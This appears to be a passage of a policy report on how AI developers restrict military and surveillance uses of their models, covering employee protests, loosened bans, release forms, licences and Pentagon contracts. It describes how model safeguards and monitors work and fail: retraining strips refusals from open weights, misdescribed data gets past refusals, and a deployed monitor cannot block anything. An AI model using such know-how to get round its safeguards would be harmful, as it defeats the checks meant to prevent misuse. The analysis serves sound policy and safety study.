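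Developers also know where their systems fail. Google employees protesting against another Pentagon deal in April 2026 wrote that AI systems "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg News' *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports that they also said their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Nolan's source said more specifically that Google had neither trained nor evaluated its general-purpose models for such purposes. In late 2023, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, also said that most AI products on offer were not yet mature enough to meet the department's own ethical principles.

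Unreliability is a reason for a developer to wait or to warn the buyer, but that reason weakens as models improve. An army can also run tests that the developer never sees. If a system helps soldiers hit the right target, withholding it could lead to more civilian deaths. Disagreements about whether a system is reliable enough are hard for outsiders to settle because the developer has the general test results and the army has the operational ones.

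An appeal to conscience doesn't depend on results. Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electrical grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to question her role when she learned of Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped working the day after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

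Conscience is a good reason for an individual to leave a company, but a weaker basis for the company's rules. A large firm employs people with very different consciences, including some who think they have a duty to help arm their country. But staff who build general-purpose systems have a better complaint than people who join an arms maker, because their employer changed the purpose of their work after they had done it. Laura Nolan (not the reporter cited above), who resigned from Google over Maven, says these engineers didn't necessarily expect to work for a defence contractor. People still disagree about whether this entitles them to a veto or only to fair notice and a way out.

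### The case for supplying

Many engineers say that tools are neutral. The strongest version of this argument is that the person who picks a target controls the harm, and that a developer that bans a whole class of customer also blocks harmless work. For example, Oracle uses Meta's Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can make repairs faster, according to *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* by Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs. But repaired military aircraft go back into service, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, considers it disingenuous to contribute to "warfighting platforms" while claiming no part in weapons.

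The Polaroid case shows the limits of neutrality as a defence. An identity-card camera is about as neutral as equipment can be, and a factory might use one for staff badges, but Polaroid was deciding whether to supply a state known to issue passbooks. The defence is stronger for a developer that publishes a model for everyone, because it has no particular customer to judge.

The argument that another supplier will take the contract is harder to answer, because that supplier may care less about what the customer does. The Intercept (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal in February 2026 after Anthropic had failed to agree terms. Even Wiener (1948) accepted part of the argument in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, conceding that scientists who suppressed such work would only leave it to the least responsible engineers.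 He still kept out of it himself and advised others to choose fields far from war.

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams considers whether to refuse work that someone else would do anyway. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, could take a job in a laboratory for chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and advance the research faster. Anyone who judges only by results would tell George to accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignores the difference between what George does and what happens because of someone else, and so ignores George's integrity.

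Google employees in 2018 anticipated the argument that other companies would do the work if Google refused. They wrote that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", and cited the company's motto and its reach into billions of lives (Common Dreams, 2018). Their answer concerns Google's reputation and gives no reason to think that refusing would prevent any strikes.

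A better reply is that a careful supplier is preferable to a careless one only if it keeps some control over how its technology is used. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that Google's 2026 contract gave the company no veto over uses and committed it to changing safety filters at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, told Nolan he read it in much the same way. If they are right, the Pentagon gave up very little by dealing with Google instead of an unscrupulous supplier.

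Companies that supply armed forces also justify their work as defence. OpenAI argued in its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, published in July 2026, that the balance of power could shift against democracy and human rights if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not. Ukraine is the most persuasive example, since it faces an invader that would use the same tools.

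This is a strong argument for some sales to some countries, but a much weaker one for surveillance of a country's own residents or for weapons that choose targets without human approval. It also applies poorly to open-weight models. Clegg wanted American open models to become the world standard for the sake of American security, but researchers linked to the PLA had already built ChatBIT on Llama. Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, particularly how much a given restriction would hamper an army, and neither armies nor developers publish much about that.

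The political objection to letting developers decide is that nobody elected them. OpenAI says that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it made the more modest claim that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". An executive who cuts off an army's software during a war may affect the outcome without being accountable to voters.

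One reply is that a company that declines a contract isn't governing anyone, and the government can still buy elsewhere or pass a law. Another is that the law may lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can already buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance that Congress never specifically approved. A third is that the people affected often have no vote. South Africa's government was not accountable to the Black majority who had to carry passbooks, and the United Nations called for sanctions throughout the 1960s, according to Boston Art Review.

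OpenAI accepts that a developer may sometimes refuse, because its principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without appropriate human judgment. The disagreement is therefore about how much a developer should refuse. A company with many competitors can turn down work as any other business does. But when only a few companies make the best models, a refusal starts to look like public policy, and the Pentagon treated it that way in its dispute with Anthropic. Narrow refusals that a company publishes in advance are easier to defend than case-by-case discretion, because legislators can see them and respond.

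### Deciding before the uses are known

A developer has to set these limits without knowing exactly what its product will do. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time its social effects are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

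Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse, rather than relying on better forecasting. This favours starting with a limited release or a short contract, since the developer can offer more later.

Developers can foresee military use, at least in outline, more easily than Collingridge's account might suggest. ArduPilot's developers could foresee it, and OpenAI banned military use while the Pentagon was still working out what it might do with language models.

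David Collingridge's point that a technology becomes expensive to change once it is established also applies to a developer's own rules. A ban on military work costs a company almost nothing while its product isn't good enough for an army to want. Once the product is good enough, keeping the ban means turning down contracts that competitors are willing to sign.

### How OpenAI, Meta and Google loosened their bans

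Three large AI developers relaxed their restrictions within about 13 months.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No use of the service "to harm yourself or others", with weapons as an example | Clearer rules; room for national security work that fits its mission |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | US defence and security agencies and their contractors may use Llama | American security; making American open models the global standard |
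| Google, February 2025 | No weapons; no "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Work consistent with international law and human rights, if benefits substantially outweigh risks | AI has become a general-purpose technology; democracies should lead |

OpenAI did not announce its change. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), a spokesperson first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He later added that OpenAI hoped to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The later explanation is more convincing because "military and warfare" was already quite easy to understand. Suchman noticed that the narrower wording still allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as the work didn't directly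 involve weapons.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit developing, procuring and using weapons. They also prohibit national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses unless OpenAI has reviewed and approved them, and they allow exceptions for particular partners. The principles that guide those approvals allow OpenAI to support offensive military operations, and they subject targeting systems to "heightened scrutiny" rather than an outright ban. OpenAI now has more discretion over military uses than it had under the old ban, which seems at odds with its view that elected institutions should make these decisions.

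Meta made its announcement shortly after the news about ChatBIT, and Gizmodo noted that the announcement departed from the company's acceptable use policy. Clegg named 14 companies that would bring Llama to government agencies, including Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Scale AI was retraining the model to help security teams plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) extended access to allied governments. Lifting the ban probably made the most difference to large contractors, because their lawyers check the terms.

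Google's 2018 principles restricted military work less than many people remember. The weapons clause covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury. A company could argue that software for analysing drone footage, such as Maven's, fell outside it. Google also said at the time that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue.

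Google's *Responsible AI*, the February 2025 post that announced the new principles, cited global competition for AI leadership in a complicated geopolitical landscape and said that other bodies, including the G7, had published common standards since 2018. Google still promises to weigh benefits against risks, as it did then, but it no longer lists applications that it will refuse whatever the benefits. Competition with authoritarian states may explain why Google wanted to do more defence work, but the company didn't explain why that required dropping the clause on surveillance.

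### What employees asked for in 2026

In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI tried to deal with the replacement problem. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urged the leaders of both companies to stand together in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reports that the total later reached nearly 900 and that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware work at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

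On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject the classified Pentagon deal. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google signed the deal within days. The letter eventually gathered around 1,000 names, according to the researcher who spoke to Nolan. Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes his own attempts to stop the deal from inside, including appeals to senior managers.

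These petitions don't measure opinion across the industry, since they count only people who were willing to sign, and some Google staff didn't know about the April 2026 letter. Even so, the 2018 Maven letter had about four times as many signatures, although it asked for more. It said that Google should not be in the business of war, while the 2026 signers mostly objected to classified work and a couple of specific uses.

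Laura Nolan attributes employees' loss of influence partly to layoffs and partly to changes at Google after Maven, when the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026, Google could also point out that its competitors had already accepted similar terms. Pressure had some effect at OpenAI. After staff dissent and a customer boycott, Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

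Some DeepMind staff in Britain have sought union representation. On 12 November 2026, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). About 1,000 employees would qualify for membership if the effort succeeds. British law would then require Google to bargain with the unions over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which military contracts it signs.

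## Choosing a form of release and the control it leaves

Once a developer has decided which uses to refuse, its ability to enforce that decision depends mostly on how it released the system. The main forms of release differ in whether the developer can see how people use the system, change it afterwards, refuse one request while still answering others, and switch it off.

| Form of release | See the use? | Change the system? | Refuse a request? | Switch it off? |
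|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published source code | No | Only the official version; existing copies stay as they are | No | No |
| Open weights | No | Only later releases | Only through trained refusals, which users can remove | No |
| Hosted model | Yes, within its privacy promises | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software in a customer's own cloud account | Only what the customer lets the software report back | By offering updates, which the customer may decline | Only through checks inside the copy | Sometimes, through an expiring licence or the cloud provider |
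| Classified deployment (Anthropic's Claude Gov) | No | No; it can only offer a replacement model | Only through trained refusals | No |

A "yes" here means only that the developer has the ability. A company that can cut off a customer may still prefer to keep the revenue.

### Code and weights that anyone can download

ArduPilot's maintainers can remove a feature from the next official version, but anyone who wants it can keep flying the old one. They also can't permanently block certain uses, because an autopilot follows a route regardless of what the drone is carrying, and a user who dislikes a check in the code can delete it.

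Releasing open weights leaves a developer in almost the same position, except that the developer can first train a language model to decline certain requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users can remove safeguards much more easily from open models than from closed ones, by retraining the model or cutting out code that enforces the limits. An army may well have both the skill and a reason to do this, though many users have neither.

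Researchers have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen recent methods. Some are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are designed to damage its general abilities as it does, leaving whoever retrained it with a useless model. The team tested six of the methods on four open models under prolonged retraining, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On one version of Llama, the protected models could end up almost as harmful as the unprotected one. But one method kept harmfulness low on one model, and some runs produced a harmful model only by making it less capable.

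The developer is at a basic disadvantage because it has to choose its defence before release, while the person who downloads the model can decide afterwards how much effort to put into defeating that defence. So when a developer describes an open model as tamper-resistant, an outsider should ask how much retraining it withstood.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after filtering out text related to dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the team saw no damage to unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use dangerous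 information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood retraining and supplied information together.

This research offers little to a developer worried about surveillance. Filtering helps when the danger lies in a particular body of knowledge, such as how to modify a virus. An intelligence agency that wants to translate intercepted calls needs ordinary fluency in two languages, and a translation model without that fluency is useless. The agency would also supply the secret material itself, and filtering failed in that situation. A model trained to refuse harmful requests probably wouldn't refuse to translate a phone call, because the request looks harmless. Durable safeguards, if anyone achieves them, will probably do more to stop amateurs from making weapons than to stop agencies from using models.

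### Hosted models and customers' own cloud accounts

A hosted model gives the developer the most control because every request goes through the developer's computers. The commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate real-time safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy.

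These protections can also hinder people with good reasons for asking. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases look much the same whoever asks them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

A host can read a request but, as in the call-search example, often has to guess at its purpose. Better monitoring can only partly make up for that.

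Many customers don't want to send their data to a developer's servers, so companies also sell software that runs in the customer's own cloud account, on computers rented from a cloud provider. The customer decides who can reach the software, and the developer sees only what it reports back. A transcription company that charges by the minute would learn how much audio a customer had processed, but not what anyone had said. It could issue licences that expire, but a customer that abused the product would keep it until the next renewal. The cloud provider could close the whole account, but it is even less likely than the developer to know what the software is doing.

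A developer that sells through an integrator has less control still. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), who teaches government procurement law, points out that a company with its own Pentagon contract has different leverage from one whose model is embedded in a contractor's platform. She argues that once the model is inside somebody else's system, enforcement depends in practice on "the technical controls the vendor can maintain". That seems right, so a developer may have much more control over one customer's use of its model than another's, even when both have accepted identical terms.

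### What Anthropic can do to a deployed Claude

The most detailed public account of a classified deployment comes from a lawsuit brought by Anthropic. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. In early 2026 the government blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on military use, and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The court record describes what Anthropic could still do to a model after delivering it.

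Anthropic could do very little to control how Claude Gov was used. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov has only some of the commercial model's protections. A monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The usage policy is also looser. As of January 2026, for example, it allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

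Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The model doesn't change on its own or take updates as ordinary software does, so Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one to change anything. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise those tests. Anthropic can still shape later versions, but only by supplying a model that the customer can inspect and reject.

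Judge Lin therefore called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If the Pentagon had used Claude to monitor Americans, Anthropic could have found out only from a leak, a news report or a contractor. According to the government, an Anthropic executive once made a comment to a software vendor questioning Claude's use in a military operation. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

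Much of this evidence comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, and the company had an interest in it. The government had accused Anthropic of being a potential saboteur, so Anthropic's defence was stronger if it had no way to interfere. But the government didn't rebut the evidence. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told the court that the company was reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the Pentagon's use of Claude. A week later his next declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from later versions. The government had reason to keep making the claim if it was true, so the claim was probably false.

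Developers usually have the opposite incentive, to make their control sound stronger than it is. In 2025, someone who read only Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance might easily have assumed that the company could detect a breach.

Ending the contract would not have switched Claude off either, because the Pentagon would still have had to remove the model from its own networks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the removal if the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but the Pentagon might not have cooperated if Anthropic had ended the contract. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was available.

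### OpenAI's cloud-only design

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the same day the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the government's new name for the Defense Department) (2026) describes a design that leaves the developer much more control than Claude Gov does.

The Pentagon uses the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI runs its own layer of checks around them, which it calls a safety stack. The checks include classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as permitted and prohibited requests, and OpenAI can update these classifiers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says it won't supply models without safety training or install models on edge devices, which are computers in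 the field, such as one aboard a drone. It also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

If the design works as described, it resembles a hosted model on a secret network. OpenAI could notice a prohibited use, tighten the checks and block a request, none of which Anthropic could do. It is less certain that OpenAI could switch the system off in a crisis. It has a legal right to terminate, but Tillipman doubts that it could use that right in practice when national security is at stake. But she considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal, because it could prevent misuse that a contract can only address afterwards.

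Keeping the models in the cloud mainly protects against their use in autonomous weapons. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself, which is reasonable for a drone that has to choose a target after losing its radio link. But a model in the cloud can still help choose targets beforehand. Tillipman cites another *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran through software made by Palantir, a large defence contractor. People may still approve each target, but Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that staff using Israel's Lavender system spent less than a minute reviewing targets that the AI had generated.

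A cloud-only rule does almost nothing to prevent surveillance, since an analyst at a desk can use a cloud model to search a database of phone locations. OpenAI seems to recognise this. It cites the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its own staff, but not the cloud, as reasons the Pentagon can't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's control therefore depends mostly on its safety stack, which Amodei thinks can't provide it. In a leaked memo to his staff, he called such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. Amodei runs a competitor that had just lost the government's business, and he later apologised over the memo, as Fortune (2026) reported. His technical argument is still good. A model lacks information about whether a human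 will review its answer or whether the data it is given belongs to Americans, and a user can often get past a refusal by misdescribing the data. The same is true of Claude. The argument applies less to OpenAI's cleared staff, who might find out where a dataset came from if they are close enough to the work.

Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* concedes that these engineers arguably give OpenAI a better view than Anthropic would have had. But it notes that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, and it questions whether OpenAI would refuse if the Pentagon asked it to remove a safeguard.

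Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records The Intercept obtained by suing. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety settings. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with Google's reported promise to change its own settings on request. A developer can therefore operate the filters even though it has promised to change them when the customer asks. OpenAI's contract also allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the published wording doesn't settle Tillipman's question of which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a lawful use.

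The design was also incomplete when OpenAI announced it. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that the company would enforce its limits partly through technical systems it had not yet built. That week Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's national security policy in the US, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder.

Another gap concerns who can use the services. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can't use them under the agreement. Laperruque asks what would stop one of these agencies from getting another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it. Checking the user's account wouldn't catch this, because the account holder would have permission.

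Despite these doubts, OpenAI's design is better than Claude Gov's for a developer that wants to learn about breaches. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's design, but they could learn a good deal by asking who can read the classifiers' results, who can change the settings, and whether OpenAI has ever blocked a Pentagon request that the Pentagon considered lawful.

### What each form costs

The forms of release that give a developer the most control tend to reach the fewest people. Anyone with a suitable computer can use a downloaded model, including a clinic with a poor internet connection or a student with no money. A hosted model requires an account, a network connection and usually payment. Government work adds long delays. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance,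 and spent months on security testing before approving an OpenAI product even for unclassified work.

Control also reduces privacy. A developer can detect surveillance uses of a hosted model only by examining what its customers send. In the call-search example, this would mean scanning the private conversations of people who may not know that anyone recorded them, so one more company would have access to their calls. The scanning might protect them from something worse, but it is still an intrusion. A hospital or a law firm has good reason to prefer a model that runs on its own computers and sends no data to the developer.

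Customers also worry that a developer could disable a product they rely on. In the memorandum that justified blacklisting Anthropic, Michael warned that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had no means of doing so, yet the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI, which described far more technical control. Laperruque finds it puzzling that the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what look like the same restrictions, with stronger enforcement. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted to enforce explicit prohibitions of its own. If she is right, the Pentagon was less concerned about a developer's technical control than about its claim to decide when to use that control.

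Outside scrutiny is easiest when the weights are public. Zloczower and colleagues had the models to experiment on, so they could show that safeguards wear away, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so that others could study them. Researchers can query a hosted model but can't inspect its internals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that openness may also help attackers, who may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

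Classified deployments get the least scrutiny. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic itself knows little more than the public about how Claude Gov is used.

A developer that can't decide between these forms should probably start with a hosted model, because it can publish the weights later but can't recall them once they are out. Keeping the weights private may delay an army's access to a given capability by less than a year, though. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months.

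## Writing the restriction into a licence or contract

A developer that can't monitor or switch off its product has to rely on written terms. These can be a public licence, which applies to everyone who gets a copy, including people the developer may never identify, or a contract negotiated with one customer. Public licences mostly fail because nobody enforces them, while contracts with armed forces tend to fail because the customer decides what the terms mean.

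### Why open-source licences allow military use

Most free software deliberately comes with no restriction on its purpose. The free software movement holds that anyone should be able to run a program for any purpose, study it, pass it on and distribute modified versions. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) accept in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* that a ban on particular uses contradicts these freedoms. The Open Source Initiative uses the Open Source Definition to judge whether a licence counts as open source. Clause 6 of the definition similarly forbids a licence from stopping anyone using a program in a particular field. It gives business and genetic research as examples, but the rule also protects weapons makers.

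The rule has a practical basis. A large program may combine code from hundreds of authors, and if one banned military use while another banned oil companies, nobody could safely use the combination without checking every author's restrictions. Authors would also ban things that other authors support.

ArduPilot's maintainers publish the autopilot under the GNU General Public License, which lets a recipient remove any further restriction that somebody adds. Their code of conduct can therefore bind the development team but not an army that downloads the code. OpenAI released Whisper under the shorter MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, so OpenAI's warning about surveillance has no legal force.

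### Licences that ban uses

Some developers have given up the open-source label to ban uses they object to. In the early 2000s, the programmer Douglas Crockford added one sentence to the MIT licence on his software for handling JSON, a common data format: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." He didn't define either word. Crockford has said that IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption and that he gave the company permission to do evil. The sentence worried careful companies but was unlikely to deter anyone with bad intentions.

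The Hippocratic License, which the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published in 2019, prohibits harm that violates the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its third version lets a developer add modules on subjects such as military activities and mass surveillance. These terms are much more precise than a ban on "evil", but governments argue for years about whether a particular bombing campaign violates human rights, and a software author has no better way to settle the question.

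AI developers have mostly used Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, which researchers first proposed in 2018. A RAIL lets people copy and modify a model but bans a list of uses. The one for BLOOM, a multilingual language model, prohibits using the model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven such licences and finds that almost all the licences cover discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

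McDuff and colleagues also run an online tool that builds a RAIL from a menu of clauses. People made just over 300 licences with it in 14 months, and seldom chose the clauses on warfare or on injury and death. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine how a text generator could lead to someone's death.

Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 bans military uses, warfare and espionage, but lists them as examples of activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals". A contractor could argue that summarising repair manuals for an air force presents no such risk. The policy's privacy clause prohibits processing sensitive personal information only when this is done without the "rights and consents required by applicable laws", so it adds no restriction where the law requires no consent.

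Meta's policy for Llama doesn't mention the exemptions Meta has granted since 2024. Meta has opened Llama to national security users in the United States and nine allied countries, and to NATO and EU institutions. Meta can exempt whomever it likes from its own terms, but anyone who reads only the policy will misunderstand who may use Llama for war.

### How the terms get lost

On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, the RAIL share of licensed models rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024, according to McDuff and colleagues. In a 2025 study, they put it at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences. The share fell even though the number of models with use restrictions grew from about 42,000 to almost 80,000, because the site as a whole grew much faster.

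Google has since dropped its restrictions on the Gemma family of open models. The *Gemma Terms of Use* listed prohibited uses, but Google released the newest version under Apache 2.0, an ordinary open-source licence, according to *Gemma 4* (2026).

Restrictions also tend to disappear as a model moves between projects. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from Hugging Face models into about 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the developer removed restrictive terms by releasing the application under a permissive licence. AI-specific licences, which contain most of the bans on particular uses, survived this step only 0.4% of the time. Something similar happens when people build new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a 2025 study of two million models, found that Gemma's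 earlier licence most often changed to Apache or MIT, although Google required anyone redistributing the model to include its terms.

These figures measure paperwork and don't show how many people used a model for a purpose its developer had banned. Someone who puts a permissive label on a restricted model doesn't gain the right to lift the restriction, but the next user may never see the ban. Even the easiest conditions get lost. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that only 5.75% of applications kept a model's copyright notice when the model came with proper documents. All these audits covered public projects, and a large defence contractor is probably more careful.

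### Enforcing a public licence

To enforce a restriction, a developer first has to find out about a breach. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for this are "severely lacking", because a program that scans code may detect a restricted model but usually can't detect how it is used. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations of the Llama policy, but this works only if someone outside the company notices one. In the case of ChatBIT, the Chinese military researchers themselves published the evidence that they had used Llama.

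A developer that finds a breach may still have a weak case. A licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because a court could treat them as purely functional. The terms might still count as a contract, but a contract binds only people who deal with the developer, and someone who gets the weights from a third party may never have agreed to anything. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect.

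When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an order to stop a banned use. This was true even for obvious violations, such as using open image generators to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, which almost all the licences prohibited. The San Francisco city attorney sued website operators over such pictures, but on behalf of the public and under California's business law. The lack of lawsuits by developers doesn't prove that the terms are unenforceable, since suing thousands of anonymous users is expensive and embarrassing. Still, the companies could afford lawyers, and their inaction gives users little reason to worry about being sued.

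Copyright clearly protects ordinary source code, so an autopilot's developers would be in a stronger legal position than a model's. They would still have to word a ban carefully. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, a US appeals court held that breaking a licence's rules isn't always copyright infringement. The permission has to depend on following the rule, and the breach has to involve a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying. Otherwise the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Flying a drone into an air base requires no more copying of the autopilot than flying it around a field, so breaking a ban on military use might not infringe copyright.

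### Three kinds of wording for a military customer

A company that sells directly to an armed force can at least have it sign a contract that restricts use. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that restrictions on government use are quite normal. When a US agency buys ordinary commercial software, it starts from the seller's standard terms and has to negotiate for broader rights. In 2025 the Pentagon used a more flexible type of agreement, called an Other Transaction, for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The terms of such an agreement are whatever the two sides negotiate.

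In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, as Tillipman reports.

Anthropic wanted named exceptions, which prohibit a use even if the law permits it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it asked for two, "the mass domestic surveillance of Americans" and "fully autonomous weapons". The Pentagon's standard, "all lawful uses", contains no such exceptions. OpenAI and Google accepted that standard and added wording about surveillance and weapons, which looks like a compromise. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, while the wording of Google's is known from press reports.

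The differences are easier to see with two examples.

### Testing the clauses on bought data

An agency could buy phone-location records for a large American city from a data broker and have a language model work out who attended several protests. An "all lawful uses" clause would allow this wherever the law does, and US authorities can already buy and analyse such data.

Anthropic's exception was meant for cases like this. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways "existing law was not written to address". The exception would probably cover the protest search, since most of the people in the records are under no suspicion. But "mass" doesn't specify a number, and an agency could argue that analysing records it already owns isn't surveillance.

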